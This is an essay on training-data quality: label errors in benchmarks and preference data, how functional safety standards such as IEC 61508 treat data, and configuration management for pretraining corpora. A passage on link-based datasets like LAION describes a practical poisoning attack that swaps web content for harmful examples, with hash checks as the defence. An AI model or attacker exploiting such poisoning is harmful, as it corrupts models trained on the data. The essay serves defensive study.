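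That is an average of at least 3.3% of labels across the ten datasets. The rate was 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 5.83% for the ImageNet validation set and about 10% for QuickDraw, a large collection of doodles. The true rates are probably higher, since nobody checked the items that the models hadn't flagged.

Correcting the errors didn't change the ranking of the tested models, but Northcutt and colleagues also found that larger models reproduced systematic label errors more than smaller ones did. More capable models are better at learning how annotators label, including their mistakes. On ImageNet with corrected labels, the small ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the prevalence of mislabelled images rose by just 6%.

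*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) collected the answers of 114 models to seven benchmarks, four on preferences and three on factual questions. Stronger models are normally more likely to match the reference answer, so a reference answer is suspect when they match it less often. After removing uninformative items, the paper flagged 874 of 19,164. Of these, 81% had a wrong reference answer or no single best answer. One reference answer, for example, stated that women in Japan are expected to take the lead in business meetings. The rate among unflagged items was 3%, which implies that roughly 6% to 7% of all the items are defective.

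GPT-5.4, rather than human experts, reached the verdicts in this audit by weighing the judgments of several strong models. That could bias the estimate downwards. In image benchmarks, *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that model judges missed about a third of the wrong labels that a human annotator caught, and almost all of them in one dataset. Text may be easier for models to judge, but it would still be worth having people check a sample. The sample needs to be random because, as *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026) notes about its own corrections to a long-document benchmark, looking where errors concentrate is efficient but can't establish the error rate of the whole set.

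Land and Bikel found that the most common cause of bad labels was a mechanical rule used to build the benchmark. For example, a script marks an answer as better because it satisfies a format, even though the other answer serves the user better. Other errors came from older datasets that benchmark builders had copied without checking. The remaining items had no stable best answer, sometimes because two options were the same. More careful annotators would help with only some of these problems.

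Estimates of labelling error in preference data depend heavily on what counts as an error. HH-RLHF is a widely used public dataset of human choices between AI answers. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) flagged 450 of the 8,552 pairs in its test split and had three models review them. One model marked 191 labels as wrong (2.2% of the split), at least two models agreed on 118, and all three agreed on 38 (0.4%). *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), however, estimates that 39% of HH-RLHF is noisy, compared with 3.6% of HelpSteer, another human-labelled dataset.

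I doubt these figures contradict each other. "Noise" can include pairs on which reasonable people differ, while the audit counted only labels that a judge would call wrong, and only among pairs it had already flagged. Flagged pairs were mislabelled only 1.7 times as often as random ones, so the audit must have missed many errors. Developers who claim a label error rate of 2% should have to say who judged the labels, how they chose the sample and what they did with ambiguous items.

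Some of this error is harmless in training. Land and Bikel note that items without a clear best answer make poor test items but can still be useful as training data, because noise averages out over many examples. Systematic errors don't average out. On the preference items Land and Bikel had flagged as mislabelled, one reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family agreed with the bad labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to them. In either case, the model seems to have learned to meet incorrect requirements.

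### Why pretraining has no labels, and where they return

In pretraining, the correct answer at each step is the next token in the text. Whoever wrote the text was not judging what a model should say. There are no labelling guidelines or adjudicators, and there is no annotator agreement to measure with kappa. Some pages do contain judgments, such as star ratings or marked exam answers, but the model learns them as it learns any other text.

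This changes what counts as an error in the data. If a forum post claims that antibiotics cure flu, a model that predicts its words correctly will reproduce the claim. The post is false, but the training target is an accurate copy of it, so there is no label error. The developer could call the post a defect only if a data requirement excluded false medical claims, and somebody would have to decide which claims are false.

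Quality filters also depend on human judgments, because a team typically trains these classifiers on pages that people or other models have rated. If the team rates 10,000 pages and a classifier scores 10 billion, each rating affects a million pages on average. The filter may remove most dialect from the corpus if the raters tend to mark it down, and nobody could tell from the remaining text. Having a second person rate the same 10,000 pages would take little work by comparison.

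Post-training uses labels throughout, and evaluation uses them as reference answers that determine whether a model passes. Land and Bikel observe that benchmark builders rarely revisit these answers after release and often copy them into new benchmarks. If a reference answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses a mark, and a developer who then trains towards the benchmark may teach the next model the mistake.

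## Whether IEC 61508 has a counterpart to the data stages

Some functional safety specialists think their standards have no counterpart to the data stages. In *AI and Functional safety*, Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024) took the lifecycle of IEC 61511, which adapts IEC 61508 to the process industry, and sketched what a team would have to add if a safety function included a trained model. These additions include data preparation, training, testing the model and monitoring its inputs for drift. According to their slides, existing functional safety standards don't cover these phases, although some methods from IEC 61508 may be relevant. Myklebust works on IEC 61508 and Lundteigen on IEC 61511, so they know what the standards contain.

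However, the claim combines several premises: that no phase has data in its name, that data work has no place in the lifecycle, that IEC 61508 doesn't treat data as something to control, and that its methods don't work for training data. Only some of these are true.

### No phase produces a training set

IEC 61508 gives software its own lifecycle inside the realisation phase. The steps are the safety requirements specification, the validation plan, design and development, integration with the hardware, procedures for operation and maintenance, and validation. The 2025 draft of the third edition divides design and development into architecture, support tools, detailed design, code implementation, module testing and integration testing. None of these steps covers collecting or labelling data or produces a training set.

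That part of the claim is correct, but it proves little. IEC 61508 has no phase for settings files either, yet it still covers the 130 °C setting in the motor program. An engineer derives the number from a safety requirement, a reviewer checks it, and a test on a real motor validates it, all in phases with other names.

### Where ISO/IEC places data work

TR 5469, the ISO/IEC technical report on functional safety and AI, has an annex (Annex D) that pairs the phases of IEC 61508 with the technical processes of ISO/IEC 5338. For software, ISO/IEC gives these pairs:

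| IEC 61508 phase | ISO/IEC 5338 processes |
|---|---|
| Software safety requirements specification | Stakeholder needs and requirements definition; system analysis |
| Validation plan for software | Verification; validation |
| Software design and development | Knowledge acquisition; AI data engineering; implementation |
| Integration of hardware and software | Integration |
| Software operation and maintenance procedures | Operation; maintenance |
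| Software validation | Validation |

The mapping puts knowledge acquisition and AI data engineering in the same IEC 61508 phase as implementation, which is where ISO/IEC 5338 places model training. If one accepts the mapping, data work has a place in the IEC 61508 lifecycle.

The annex is informative, so nobody has to accept its mapping. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022), which presented the report while it was still a draft, called the annex only "an example of mapping". But the paper also mentions that the report was written in liaison with an AI task force of the IEC team that maintains the software part of IEC 61508, so the people best placed to object had the opportunity. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) adds that courts and other outside organisations tend to treat even informative documents as evidence of how the profession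 sees its own practice. A manufacturer who claimed after an accident that training data fell outside the lifecycle would probably have to justify that claim.

The mapping is crude in places. AI data engineering appears in only one row, although a team may remove old recordings from its training set years after the design is finished. The table pairs modification and retrofit with the maintenance process alone, so a team retraining a model on new data would find no mention of data there. IEC 61508 helps by requiring a team that modifies a system to go back to whichever phase the change affects, which for new training data would be software design and development.

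Data requirements are a bit harder to place. The motor team's target that 5% of recordings should come from motors with a blocked fan looks like a requirement, but the row for software safety requirements has no data process. The target is probably best read as part of the design, like the structure of a program, with "detect overheating from a blocked fan" as the safety requirement. If so, the team has to be able to justify the 5% by reference to that requirement.

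Placing the work in a phase means that somebody must plan it, produce defined outputs and verify them. The mapping doesn't specify how to verify them or what result would be good enough. For ordinary software, IEC 61508-3 provides tables of techniques for this, including coding standards, static analysis and several kinds of testing, with stricter recommendations at higher safety integrity levels. Most of these techniques have no obvious application to 10,000 sound recordings, and they don't work well on the finished model either. Ladkin points out that the techniques in IEC 61508 can't handle "black box" software, whose internal structure nobody can analyse, and that statistical evaluation, the theoretical alternative, is controversial for safety-related software.

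ISO/IEC concedes much of this in the same report. It describes the usual way of developing AI models as having "inherent gaps" when measured against functional safety standards. One of its examples is a warehouse robot that makes a protective stop if a neural network's depth image shows a safety violation. The analysis asks how many images, across different classes, are sufficient for training, but gives no number. (Annex C of the report and ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for road vehicles, have suggestions for filling this gap.)

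### Data in the definition of software

IEC 61508 includes data in its definition of software, so the premise that it ignores data is the weakest one. In a draft of part 4, IEC (1997) defined software as an "intellectual creation comprising the programs, procedures, data, rules" and associated documentation that pertain to the operation of a data processing system. According to a note, IEC added the word "data" to the ISO definition. The inclusion was therefore deliberate, and the 2010 edition keeps it. The entry for *software* in Electropedia, IEC's online vocabulary, includes data too. Because a dataset can be software under IEC's definition, the definition also removes a problem with ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, which allows only hardware and software as configuration items.

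Trained weights clearly count as software, since the running system can't produce an output without them. The case for a training set is less certain, because it is absent from the running system and arguably pertains to the system's construction, not its operation. But source code is also absent from the running system, since the processor only runs the compiled program, and Electropedia still lists source code, requirements and even check lists among its examples of software. The scope of part 3 in the draft third edition also supports including the training set, because it covers both software that forms part of a safety-related system and software "used to develop" one. The training set for a safety function therefore fits fairly comfortably within the standard, although the drafters in 1997 surely didn't have training sets in mind.

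IEC 61508 covers only systems that carry out safety functions, so a general-purpose chatbot is outside its scope. Developers can borrow the standard's methods for managing a pretraining corpus, but its requirements don't apply unless somebody builds the resulting model into a safety function.

### What Annex G asks for

Annex G of the 2010 edition of IEC 61508-3, which IEC classes as informative, covers "data driven systems". The term refers to a finished system that people then adapt with data. *Functional Safety of Data Configured Devices*, a blog post from the chip manufacturer Analog Devices, gives the example of a laser scanner that guards a robot. Before use, somebody has to set the scanner's range, its resolution and the zones in which it should detect people.

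How much Annex G recommends depends on how far the data can change the system. For a device with a few parameters, the team should specify each data item, verify that the running system contains the right data, validate all combinations of values and prevent changes afterwards. Ten settings with four values each, for example, give about a million combinations, which a test program can work through. If the data can change the system more extensively, the team should also check the data for consistency and against rules, and validate that they match the real world, for example that the map in a railway system matches the actual track.

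Annex G is only guidance, but the binding part of IEC 61508-3 also requires verifying data, including whether the values are correct.

The post's list of typical data faults shows what kind of data the annex covers. A parameter might be −1 where only positive numbers make sense, or a value might be in the wrong unit. Somebody may combine a low-power mode with a high gain that needs more power. An obstacle may be missing from an air traffic database, which is the fault most like a gap in a training set. A surveyor can find the missing obstacle by comparing the database with the landscape, but the motor team can't check its training data the same way, because it has no complete set of the sounds an overheating motor could make.

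### Calibration values, track layouts and obstacles

Other safety standards treat data similarly, and some go further than IEC 61508. Annex C of part 6 of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers software configuration. It distinguishes configuration data, which control how the software is built, from calibration data, such as an engine's idle speed, which engineers set after the build. The annex requires specifying each calibration value's purpose, valid range, unit and known dependencies on other values, then verifying that the chosen value complies. TR 5469 recommends a process similar to the annex's for controlling AI data.

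Railway signalling depends even more on data. A manufacturer develops one generic system that prevents conflicting train movements, and engineers adapt it to each station with data about its tracks, points, signals and routes. If the data wrongly show two routes as compatible, the system may let two trains onto the same piece of track even though its program is correct. European railway software standards have long had a separate clause on preparing such application data. Whoever checks the data can compare them with a track plan, one route at a time.

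DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, uses the term "parameter data item" for data in a separate file that alter a program's behaviour. The developer has to show that each element has the correct value and is consistent with the others. DO-200B covers databases of airports, routes and terrain. Its seven quality characteristics, as listed by Tom Ferrell in a message quoted in *COTS display certification* (Peter B, 2016) on a system safety mailing list, are accuracy, resolution, assurance level, traceability, timeliness, completeness and format. DO-200B also covers the chain of data handling, from the organisation that first measured the data through transmission and preparation. Because it addresses the data's origin, preparation and age, it resembles the AI data engineering process more closely than anything in IEC 61508 does. Peter B suggested considering something like it for industrial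 standards such as IEC 61508.

The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional association, finds that safety standards cover data poorly if at all, and that many treat data much like software although its properties can be very different. It, too, considers aviation a notable exception. The criticism also applies to Annex D of TR 5469, which puts data work into a phase whose techniques were written for code. SCSC later added an appendix on machine learning to its guidance on data safety.

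### What one entry does

In all these older examples, an engineer can say what a correct entry would be and what effect it would have. An obstacle database may be enormous, but each tower in it has one correct height, and changing that height affects the warnings near that tower. Training data therefore differs from application data in more than size. Four versions of the motor program show where the difference starts.

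Suppose the program protects motors with different insulation and looks up the threshold in a table, with 130 °C for class B, 155 °C for class F and 180 °C for class H. If somebody types 180 in the row for class B, class B motors get too hot and the others are unaffected. Annex G works well here because a reviewer can find the mistake by comparing three numbers with the insulation standard.

**A fitted curve.** The engineers now want to correct the sensor's readings with a straight line. They compare it with a reference thermometer when the sensor shows 0, 50, 100, 150 and 200 degrees, and fit the line by least squares. Suppose the sensor was accurate all along, but somebody recorded the last reference temperature as 190 instead of 200. At a sensor reading of x, this mistake changes the corrected temperature by

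−10 × (1/5 + (x − 100)(200 − 100) / 25,000)

where 100 is the average of the five readings and 25,000 is the sum of their squared distances from that average. At a reading of 130 the change is −3.2 degrees, and the relay ends up opening at about 133 degrees instead of 130. An error at one end of the scale has moved the threshold in the middle, by an amount that depends on the other four points.

The engineer can therefore no longer specify each entry's effect separately, but can easily calculate it. Finding the mistake is slightly harder. The line is 4 degrees off both the false measurement and the correct one at 150, so the fit doesn't show which is wrong, and somebody has to measure again. There is still a correct value to find, and the approach of Annex G still works if the team validates the line as well as the points.

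**A small image classifier.** The team then trains a network on 2,000 thermal images to recognise blocked fans. Each label has a correct value, which somebody can check by opening the housing and looking at the fan. But no formula gives the exact effect of one image on the trained network. The team could measure that effect by leaving out one image at a time and retraining, which would take about a week at five minutes per run. Since training usually involves some randomness, the team would need several runs per image to separate the effect from noise. Even then, it could not say what effect each image should have had. The team also cannot trace the effect through the network. ISO/IEC notes that even networks of reduced size have too many parameters for anyone to understand how each contributes to meeting the requirements.

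Checking individual entries is still useful here, because wrong labels make the classifier worse. But even if every entry is correct, we can no longer conclude that the system does what it should. All 2,000 labels could be right and the classifier could still fail on a type of motor that isn't in any of the images.

A 1,000-token page is one part in 36 billion of a language model corpus the size of Qwen3's. Measuring its effect by leaving it out and retraining would take another full pretraining run. Unlike a thermal image, the page often has no correct value to compare it with, since it might be a poem, a product review or an argument about football. Annex G takes for granted that an entry has a correct value and a known effect, and both are missing here.

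Engineers don't always need to know what each part of a material does. Builders, for example, test samples from a batch of concrete rather than specify the effect of each grain of sand. Requirements on a dataset as a whole, such as the 5% for blocked fans, follow the same logic and are probably the most promising approach. But the concrete tests rest on long experience of how the properties of a mix relate to the strength of a wall. Developers would need comparable knowledge of how the composition of a corpus relates to a model's behaviour before they could rely on dataset requirements in the same way.

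### The standards under revision

New editions do not appear likely to close this gap soon. The third edition of IEC 61508 is the furthest along. Its part 1 was planned for publication on 7 September 2026, but the 2010 edition is still current. The committee drafts that IEC circulated in February 2025 contain no requirements for training data, though the final text may differ in detail. The draft of part 3 covers artificial intelligence only by referring to outside guidance. It also moves the advice on data-driven systems into a new Annex J, a change that Analog Devices expects to improve clarity without altering the requirements much.

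The draft of part 4 adds a definition of "software lifecycle data" as "all data produced during the software lifecycle". A filtered and labelled training set might fit that description, but the definition is broad enough to include meeting minutes too. The draft also adds three classes of software technology, an idea from TR 5469. Teams can develop class I technology under the existing functional safety standards. Class II technology can't fully comply with those standards, but analysts can identify other methods that give it the desired properties. For class III technology, analysts can't identify such methods. ISO/IEC puts the warehouse robot's neural network in class II, while a language model in a safety function would probably belong to class III.

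KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, an article by two experts from the German accident insurers' research institute, criticised this scheme before the report came out. The classes depend on whether a technology can comply with present or future standards, not on any feature of the technology itself. That is somewhat circular, since the lack of AI rules in those standards was the reason for the report.

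The classes still determine which rules apply. The draft of part 1 applies the standard unchanged to class I, and to class II in combination with additional requirements from the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series. It makes no such provision for class III software, although the draft of part 3 includes class III in its scope and refers to the ISO/IEC documents for details. The two drafts are not quite consistent, and the final edition will hopefully resolve the discrepancy.

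TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469, is a technical specification, so unlike a technical report it can contain requirements. Myklebust and colleagues present it as the next step towards a European standard that manufacturers could use to show compliance with the law. IEC's 2025 drafts cite TR 5469 with its year and TS 22440 without one, as is usual for an unpublished document. IEC has left the matter to this series, so the series will largely determine whether functional safety gets binding rules on training data.

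The railway sector has been more explicit about data but equally reluctant to add rules. In April 2026, the standards body CENELEC circulated *Railway Applications*, a draft amendment on AI to EN 50716, the European standard for railway software. Comments were due by 26 June, and publication is planned for April 2027. The amendment adds guidance but no new technical requirements. It lists three main steps in machine learning: building a training data set, building a model, and designing an algorithm to train it. It describes the work on the model and the algorithm as conventional software engineering, which teams should carry out under the existing rules if the function has a safety integrity level, but it doesn't include the data set in that description.

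The data set comes up again in one of four challenges that CENELEC isn't confident can be solved with existing techniques or ones under development. A team would have to include enough cases in the training data that any missing situation is sufficiently unlikely to occur in practice. The most concrete new advice on data sets concerns tools, such as a cloud service that generates code. If a tool depends on models or data sets that change, the team should record and manage their versions, and perhaps keep local copies, so that it can reproduce the results.

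### How far the claim holds

IEC 61508 has no data phase, but it has a phase where data work belongs, a definition of software broad enough to include a training set, and guidance for data whose correct values an engineer can state. It lacks a method for deciding whether a training set is good enough, and the 2025 drafts don't supply one. Myklebust and colleagues are therefore right on the point that matters most to practitioners, although "not covered" describes the standard too strongly.

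For a pretraining corpus, the most useful part of IEC 61508 may be configuration management, which doesn't depend on how any entry affects the model. A checklist from the 61508 Association (2023) covers whether a team prevents unauthorised changes, documents the approved ones, and can rebuild earlier baselines as well as the current one. A developer could check all three for a corpus without knowing whether its contents are true.

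## Putting a pretraining corpus under configuration management

Clause 10.3.5 of TR 5469, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), covers protecting data and model parameters. Under this clause, a team keeps its data under configuration control throughout the model's life, with records of provenance, access rights and quality metrics. "Access rights" could mean permission to open the files or to use their contents, and a developer with a web corpus needs records of both. The clause mentions data volume as a particular challenge but gives no advice on handling it.

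The four activities of configuration management took very little work for the 300-line motor program. For a web corpus, identification is still fairly easy, and status accounting and audit mostly take discipline. Change control is much harder, because correcting the corpus doesn't correct a model already trained on it.

### What to freeze

A model's training text is the output of a long chain of programs. Freezing only that text would be like archiving a compiled program without its source code. The team could train on the text again, but couldn't find out why a page is missing, or fix a faulty filter and rerun it.

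*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents this chain in unusual detail for Dolma 3, the corpus that the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built for its Olmo 3 models. Ai2 started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl snapshots. Rules about length, symbols, repetition and language removed 84.6% of them, leaving 38.7 billion. Removing exact copies reduced these to 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies left 9.8 billion. Finally, cutting repeated passages of 500 bytes or more left 9.7 billion documents and 36.5 trillion bytes of text.

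All these numbers depend on settings, some of them easy to overlook. The team divided the documents into 32 shards and looked for near-copies within each one. Two near-copies in different shards could presumably both survive, so a different division would produce a slightly different corpus. A reasonably complete baseline would contain at least the following:

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Raw crawl | The snapshots and the stored pages themselves, since the websites may have changed |
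| Extraction and filter code | The exact version and settings of each program, for each document if the version changed midway |
| Filter models | The weights of each classifier, and the prompt if the filter is a language model |
| Deduplication | The similarity threshold, the division into shards and the rule for which copy to keep |
| Tokenizer | The vocabulary file and the rules for splitting text |
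| Mixture weights | The share of each source and how often the model sees it |
| Data order and random seeds | The sequence of batches, or everything needed to recompute it |
| Synthetic text | The output, the prompt, the generator model and any source document |

A tool's name is often not enough information to repeat a processing step. Ettinger and colleagues extracted text from scientific PDFs with versions 0.1.49 to 0.1.53 of their own software, so the name alone doesn't identify which version processed a given paper. They used two sizes of Gemma 3, a Google language model, to find personal information in the same PDFs. Repeating that step would require both sets of weights and the exact prompts.

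The mixture can change a corpus as much as the filters do. Dolma 3's pool contains 137 billion tokens of code, but the training mix has 409 billion because the team repeated much of it. Web text fell from 8.14 trillion tokens to 4.51 trillion. Two models with the same mix may also have been trained on different amounts of it. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for methods that try to detect whether a given text was in a model's training data, reports that the 7B version of the earlier OLMo 2 was trained on one pass through its mix and the 32B version on one and a half, so the larger model was trained on about half of the text twice.

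The order of the data also belongs in the baseline. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026) describes an open Swiss model whose team froze the list of datasets before each training stage. The program that picks the next document works from the full list, so adding a dataset halfway through a stage would have made it silently repeat some documents and skip others.

A log of the data read during training can still differ from what the final model learned. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team on the first Apertus project tried a faster number format late in training. After about 300 billion tokens, the model's predictions became much worse, so the team resumed from an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights). The record has to mark such discarded stretches, or it will include training that had no effect on the final weights.

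### Manifests and hash trees

A manifest lists everything in a baseline. The entry for a web page might include its address, the date of the crawl, any known licence, the version of each program that processed it, and a hash of the final text.

The hashing takes little compute or storage. Suppose a corpus has 15 trillion tokens at 4 bytes each, or 60 TB. A single processor core hashing 1 GB per second would need about 17 hours. A hundred cores would need ten minutes, if the disks could keep up. With a 32-byte hash for each of 20 billion documents, the hashes would take up 640 GB, about 1% of the size of the text. For Dolma 3's actual web pool, the same assumptions give about ten hours on one core and 310 GB of hashes.

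A hash tree avoids the need to compare or sign 640 GB of hashes. A program joins the hashes of documents 1 and 2 and hashes the result, does the same for documents 3 and 4, and so on. It then pairs the new hashes in the same way until only one, the root, is left. A change to any document changes every hash above it, including the root, so the root's 32 bytes identify the whole corpus.

A hash tree can also be used to check whether a single page was in the corpus. Twenty billion documents need 35 levels, because 2^34 is about 17 billion and 2^35 about 34 billion. To prove that a page was included, the developer supplies the page and 35 hashes, one per level, which total 1,120 bytes. Anyone who has the root hash can recompute the path and check that the result matches it. Proving that a page was absent takes slightly more preparation. If the team sorts the documents by hash before building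 the tree, it can show the two adjacent documents that the missing page would have fallen between. Both proofs work only for an exact text, since a copy with one extra comma has a different hash.

Hashes are particularly useful when a developer trains on rented computers, where the risk of someone manipulating the training data is higher, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards text. The developer can compute the root before sending the data and again on the rented machines. If the roots match, nobody changed the data in between, but the corpus may still contain false or malicious text that was there from the start.

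Getting everything into the manifest is harder than computing it. Xu and colleagues had to discard their first training run for the 8B version of Apertus 1.5, partly because they had no single manifest. The corpus was spread across several people's scratch directories, and the launch scripts found only some of it, so the model trained without the high-quality English web text, the mathematics and the code. The team had also set the learning rate too high. The model's average error in predicting text eventually recovered, but its evaluation scores did not, so an engineer who watched only the prediction error might have concluded that the problem had gone away. A launch script that compared its inputs with a manifest would have stopped the run before training began.

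### A dataset of links

Some datasets contain no content to hash. LAION-5B, which the German nonprofit LAION released in 2022, is a list of more than five billion image addresses with captions, and each user has to download the images. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) lists storage costs, privacy and copyright as the reasons publishers choose this format. The LAION-5B images would take up several hundred terabytes.

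Freezing a dataset's list of web addresses doesn't freeze the data. The content at an address can change between the day the publisher lists it and the day someone downloads it, and the address may get a new owner. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could exploit this to replace 0.01% of a smaller LAION dataset with harmful examples for about $60. They suggest that the publisher add a hash of each image to the list, so the downloading program can discard any image that doesn't match. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets they examined began publishing such hashes after the researchers contacted them.

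This defence can remove much of the dataset. The researchers had the original images from a 2018 collection of 3.3 million and downloaded the same addresses again in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would therefore have rejected 62% of the available images, although many had probably only been resized or recompressed. A hash that tolerates small changes would keep more of them, but an attacker could design an image to fool it.

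Storing the content avoids this loss but can preserve mistakes. Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots of all its articles, and many language models train on them. If somebody vandalises an article just before a snapshot and an editor repairs it ten minutes later, the snapshot permanently keeps the vandalised version. Carlini and colleagues suggest waiting before adding new edits to a snapshot, so that editors have time to undo the bad ones.

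LAION-5B is also an example of a baseline that its publisher had to correct after release. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it contained links to suspected child sexual abuse images, and LAION withdrew the dataset. In August 2024, LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child protection organisations and the Stanford researchers. The lists included hashes, so LAION could find the material without its staff having to look at it.

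This worked reasonably well as a correction to a list. Anyone with a copy of the old version could compare it with the new one and delete the entries that were missing from the new one. But LAION could not delete the images that other people had already downloaded, or change the image generators already trained on the dataset, including early versions of Stable Diffusion.

### Records for synthetic text

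Some of the text in recent corpora, including Qwen3's, comes from other models and was never on the web.

What a team needs to store for synthetic data depends on the generator. For Apertus 1.5, Xu and colleagues used a script that shuffles the sections of a long document to create an exercise in which the model must restore their order. Anyone with the document, the script and its random seed can reproduce the exercise. Text from a language model is harder to reproduce because, even with the same prompt and settings, tiny numerical differences between computers can change one word, which may change everything after it. If the developer used another company's model through an online service, that company may since have replaced it. The safest approach is to store the text itself, with the prompt, the settings and the generator's exact version as its provenance.

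A team could easily forget to record the source document for model-generated text. Suppose a model turns a web page into ten questions and answers, and the page's owner later withdraws permission to use it. Searching the corpus for the page's address or hash would find the original, but not the questions and answers. The team can find those only if each one is linked to the page.

### What open projects have recorded

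Several projects publish enough records for outsiders to judge how well they have done. Their methods differ mainly in which parts of the chain they document.

*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes an 8 TB corpus of only public domain and openly licensed text. Most web pages carry no clear licence, so projects that want more text have to decide whether to use such pages. The first Apertus project used robots.txt, a file in which website owners can tell crawlers to stay away. Hernández-Cano and colleagues checked these files for the largest domains as of January 2025 and removed blocked content from crawls going back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the multilingual ones. They used content from domains that had no such file.

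That default greatly affects how much data is kept. For one collection of web pages with images, Xu and colleagues estimated that removing the domains that had opted out would discard about 2% of the images, while keeping only domains in their robots.txt database would discard about 96%. A good manifest should therefore distinguish pages whose owners allow crawling from pages whose owners' preferences are unknown. For datasets that no longer contain the original page addresses, the Apertus 1.5 team similarly records that it could not check for opt-outs.

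Developers still record dataset versions inconsistently. For the first Apertus release, Hernández-Cano and colleagues give exact versions of FineWeb-Edu and FineWeb-2, two web corpora from Hugging Face, but no version for several other datasets, such as DCLM-Edu. The Apertus 1.5 team has clearly improved on this by maintaining a public list of versions and licences for the whole mixture.

Versions matter because datasets are built from other datasets. The arXiv papers in Dolma 3 came from Proof-Pile-2, which had taken them from RedPajama. If RedPajama's copy of the papers turns out to have a fault, a developer whose records mention only Dolma 3 wouldn't know that the fault affects its model. The developer has to record every source back to the original crawl or archive.

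Releasing a corpus is not quite the same as releasing a record of the data used to train a model. Ai2 (2025) wrote in its December 2025 newsletter that it had released Dolma 3 in full, but Ettinger and colleagues note in a footnote that the published training mixes are reconstructions of the data that the training runs sampled. This makes little difference for most research, but it matters for configuration management because an auditor would want to compare the record with the data the training run used, and a reconstruction could repeat a mistake in the program that produced it. *Seq vs Seq* (2025), which presents a suite of open models, comes closer to a full record because it includes the data in the order used in training.

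Hernández-Cano and colleagues carried out something like a partial audit when they compared their training method with OLMo 2's. They ran OLMo 2's published data-loading program, saved the resulting tokens and trained their own models on them. They repeated the first 20,000 steps, or 40 billion tokens for a 1B model and 80 billion for a 7B model. That is 1% to 2% of the full run, and they don't report checking the tokens against a log from Ai2's own computers. Still, an outside institution was able to rerun the program and get a usable result, which most developers don't make possible.

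Status accounting is probably the weakest of the four activities in public documentation. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 criteria for pretraining disclosure. They then compared 24 pairs of successive releases from the same families. Later releases newly met a criterion 28 times but stopped meeting one 38 times. For example, Meta's report on the first Llama named its data sources and gave the share of each, while later reports gave only broader categories.

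Islam and Zaman counted earlier documentation if the new release stated that it still applied, so a developer could lose a criterion in this audit without withdrawing the old document or ceasing to keep internal records. Configuration management requires the same kind of statement, because an accurate description of version 2's data is of little use for version 3 if nobody has recorded what changed.

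### Deletion, withdrawal and defects after training

Suppose that after a model is deployed, a woman asks the developer to delete a page about her illness, a publisher withdraws its licence, and an engineer discovers that a conversion error multiplied thousands of drug doses in the training data by ten. Each event leads to an ordinary change request for the corpus. The team finds the affected documents, removes or corrects them, and approves a new baseline.

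Even finding the documents can be difficult. Ettinger and colleagues kept only the most recently crawled copy from each group of near-identical web pages. A search for the page about the woman's illness might therefore find nothing under its original address, even though the corpus contains the same text from another site. The team needs a record of which pages deduplication merged.

Deletion also conflicts with an item on the 61508 Association's checklist, which is whether a team can rebuild earlier baselines. Rebuilding them would mean keeping the page the woman wanted deleted. A hash tree partly solves this, because the team can erase the text and keep its hash, which is enough to recompute the root. The team can then still identify the old baseline and check the rest of its documents, but nobody can rebuild it completely. The team can also use the hash to keep exact copies of the text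 out of the next corpus.

None of this affects the trained weights. For example, the Apertus 1.5 team applies opt-outs to old crawls, but it started training from the finished weights of the first Apertus, whose data reflected the opt-outs of January 2025. If a website opted out after that date, the team could exclude it from the new data, but the new model would still start with whatever the old one had learned from it. The Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS (2026) says the project plans regular updates over the coming years, so some of what the first model learned from such websites could persist through several versions.

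IEC 61508 sets out a procedure for modifying software. The team analyses the impact of the change, reverifies the changed module and every affected module, and then either revalidates the complete system or runs regression tests, depending on the required level of safety. An annex to TR 5469 states that these measures also apply to AI, but it covers only class I technology, which probably excludes language models. It is still useful to see what the procedure would require of them.

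The first difficulty is the impact analysis. An engineer can list which modules of the motor program a new threshold affects, but a document in a training corpus may have slightly changed any of the model's weights. The only safe assumption is therefore that changing a document affects the entire model.

Small training experiments can help a team evaluate larger changes to the corpus. Before adding a text source, the Apertus 1.5 team ran one in which the new source replaced 30% of the data in the final phase, and kept the source only if the results improved. A team could use the same method to estimate the effect of removing a source. But small experiments don't always predict full-scale results. The learning rate that contributed to the failed Apertus run had looked better in small tests.

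**Retraining.** The straightforward way to remove a document's influence is to train again without it. According to Ettinger and colleagues, producing the 32B thinking model of Olmo 3 took about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. A team retraining continuously could complete six or seven runs a year, for about $18 million. Retraining a frontier model would cost far more, because Olmo 3 is small by comparison. Retraining produces a new model, so the team would also have to repeat post-training and its evaluations, which took about nine of the 56 days.

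Saved checkpoints only partly reduce the retraining needed to remove pages. Suppose a model reads every document once, in random order, and the team saves its weights frequently. To remove one page, the team could return to the last checkpoint before the model read it and continue without the page, which would repeat half of the run on average. With n pages to remove, the earliest comes on average 1/(n + 1) of the way through, so removing nine pages means repeating 90% of the run and removing 99 means repeating 99%. The main pretraining phase of Olmo 3 cost roughly $2 million at the same price, so removing a single page would cost about $1 million, plus the cost of repeating the later stages.

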